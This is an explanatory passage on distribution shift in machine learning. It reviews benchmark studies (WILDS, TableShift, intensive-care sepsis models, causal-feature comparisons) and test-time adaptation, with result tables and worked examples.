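Weak baselines may explain some of the success that earlier papers reported. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training in DomainBed scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this is partly due to a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). They note that the same techniques might also improve other methods.

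### Adding unlabelled data

A hospital often has many unlabelled images, which might help a model adapt. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets. They chose each method's settings using labelled data from a separate validation domain.

The table gives scores on the shifted test data. Tumour detection is scored by average accuracy, satellite images by accuracy in the worst region, animals by macro F1, and reviews by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

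| Method | Tumours, new hospital | Satellite images | Animals, new cameras | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 53.3 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 52.3 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | – |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | – |
| Ordinary training with the missing labels added | – | 58.7 | 44.0 | 56.4 |

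Pseudo-Label trains a network on its own predictions from the start. Noisy Student first trains one network on the labelled data, then uses that network's predictions to train another on altered images. SwAV learns features from unlabelled images before any training on labels. Noisy Student and SwAV clearly beat ordinary training on the tumour and satellite image datasets, but no method did so on the other six.

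Knowing what would change helped as much as most of the methods built for shift. On tumours, ordinary training scored 70.8% without data augmentation and 82.0% with it. The augmentation included random colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. On satellite images, labels added 24 points, compared with three for the best method without them.

All the methods except CORAL had beaten ordinary training on a standard test of the shift from photographs to sketches. Success on that kind of shift was therefore a poor guide to success on these shifts.

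### Tables and changed outcome frequencies

Results on tabular data are similar. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Tuned decision-tree models lost between 1.3 points of accuracy, when predicting income in another region, and 34.5 points, when predicting students' answers at other schools. No method consistently beat the tree models. Methods designed for shift tended to lose less accuracy, but mainly because they were less accurate before the shift.

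The gap was larger where the frequency of the outcome had changed more (correlation 0.71). One reason could be that models tend to predict the more common outcome. A model that always predicts the more common outcome loses 20 percentage points of accuracy if that outcome falls from 80% of cases to 60%. Gardner and colleagues report that accuracy before the shift and the change in outcome frequency together explain over 99% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. That is surprisingly high, since a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half the variation in the gap. They may have fitted the regression without an intercept, which can greatly inflate the share of variation explained.

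They found no clear link between the gap and concept shift, whereas Liu and colleagues attributed most large performance losses on similar data to concept shift. The two findings can be compatible. If more borrowers are on furlough and the form doesn't record it, defaults become more common, and the relationship between the form's answers and default changes too.

In TableShift, methods meant to resist changed outcome frequencies didn't close the gap and often lowered accuracy. However, these methods had no data from the new domain. TableShift therefore doesn't test the base-rate corrections described earlier, which use unlabelled inputs from that domain.

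### Intensive care from 2008 to 2019

A hospital whose model is ageing can retrain it on newer data or use a method built for shift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The neural networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator from what was known four hours after admission. The methods built for shift treated each three-year period as a domain.

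Sepsis predictions worsened most over time, with AUROC falling by 0.09. The table shows the effect on 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data and method | Tested on | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–10, ordinary | 2008–10 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–10, ordinary | 2017–19 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–16, ordinary | 2017–19 | 3 | 29 |
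| 2008–16 plus 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–19, domain-adversarial | 2017–19 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–19, ordinary | 2017–19 | 4 | 23 |

Across the four outcomes, ordinary training on 2008–16 raised AUROC by up to 0.049 compared with training on 2008–10. Some methods built for shift did slightly better than ordinary training on the same years, and others did worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods made the models more robust. Tuning usually gave the part of the method meant to handle shift so little weight that it hardly affected training, and increasing the weight didn't help.

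The updated model had more data and newer data, so both could have contributed to the gain. But recency clearly mattered for sepsis and long stays, because models trained only on 2017–19 ranked those patients better still, with fewer than half as many training patients. A hospital couldn't have had those models at the start of 2017, because training them requires outcomes from the years they predict.

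### All features against causal ones

If causes keep their effects when everything else changes, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should transfer well. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular tasks, most of them from TableShift. They used published research to sort the inputs by their causal relationship to the outcome. When the outcome was diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as a consequence. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also affect weight.

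Models trained on all the inputs had the highest accuracy before and after the shift in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. They also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in seven tasks. Adding consequences of the predicted outcome to its causes as inputs improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where the researchers had identified such consequences. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to test them, IRM and four other causal methods did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs.

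The strictest causal models often used very few inputs. To predict deaths in hospital, they used five of 7,491, and in seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome. The comparison with models using arguably causal inputs is therefore fairer, and models using all the inputs still did at least as well. In theory, causal models have the lowest worst-case error if the data include every cause and the rule linking causes to the outcome stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute this, but they doubt that real datasets meet those conditions.

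### Are the tests fair?

One objection is that these benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the 16 tasks. Many inputs that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable links to the outcome. Many of the other inputs had stable links to it, so leaving them out only discarded useful information.

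A simplified version of their simulation shows when leaving an input out does pay. Suppose y = x + s·r + noise, where x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. In training, s = 1, so a model using both inputs learns to predict x + r, and a model using only x predicts x. Their mean squared errors are then

both inputs: 1 + (1 − s)²

x only: 1 + s²

In training, the model with both inputs has an error of 1 and the model without r has an error of 2. If the link reverses, so that s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. Dropping r reduces the error only if s falls below 0.5, which means the link has lost more than half its strength. The choice therefore depends on how stable r's link to the outcome is, and even a cause can have an unstable link if the data leave out something that affects that link.

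The special methods may also have had too few domains or too little tuning. PACS has four domains, which leaves three for training, and the intensive-care study also had three training periods. Many shortcuts could look stable across three domains by chance. IRM's guarantee for linear models requires enough domains that differ in suitable ways. Trying 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for every method may favour ordinary training, which has fewer hyperparameters to tune. More tuning can't fully solve this problem if the developer has no reliable way to tell which combinations will work in the new domain.

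Averages can also hide the benefit of a method designed for the worst case. In the first example with cows and camels, suppose the model is used in ten new countries, nine like the training countries and one where the background is right only 10% of the time. Ordinary training averages 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 10% = 77.5%, while a model that uses only shape averages 75%. But in the worst country, ordinary training gets 10% and the shape model still gets 75%. This objection applies less to WILDS, which scores satellite images by the worst region and reviews by one of the worst-served reviewers. Special methods gained at most three points on the satellite images and nothing on the reviews.

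### Test-time adaptation and pretrained models

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in models that adapt during use. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, without reusing its training data. A simple form updates the averages that a network uses to standardise its features.

Suppose a tumour detector relies on one feature that averages 0 in healthy tissue and 2 in tumours, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Half the training samples are tumours, so the overall average is 1, and the model flags anything above it. A new hospital's stain adds 3 to every value, so without adaptation the model flags almost everything. If half the new samples are tumours, using the new overall average of 4 as the threshold restores the original accuracy. If only 10% are tumours, the average is 3.2, and the model flags about a third of healthy samples. That is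 still much better than no adaptation, but the threshold is too low because the average reflects the drop in tumour frequency as well as the change in stain.

Another form adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, which can reinforce confident mistakes. Neither form can detect a change in the rule linking inputs to labels, since both use only unlabelled inputs.

Tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models, can adapt to shift without further training. A bank, for example, can update one by replacing old loans with recent ones in the rows it gives the model. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabDivER*, describe this as a natural way to handle complex shifts. Their method selects rows that resemble the new case but differ from each other. It improved four such models on general-purpose benchmarks, which weren't designed to test shift. On BeyondArena, which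 was designed to test shift, tabular foundation models did relatively badly on new groups.

Pretraining alone did not solve the problem in WILDS either, where many of the networks started from ImageNet or BERT weights. Developers can fine-tune a pretrained network on labels from the new domain, changing only the last layer or a small set of added parameters. This takes fewer labels than retraining the whole network, but it works only if the network has already learned the features that matter in the new domain. Fine-tuning on the old domain can also remove some of the robustness that pretraining provided. A developer with a few hundred labels from the new domain should therefore hold some out of fine-tuning and use them to compare the adapted model with the original.
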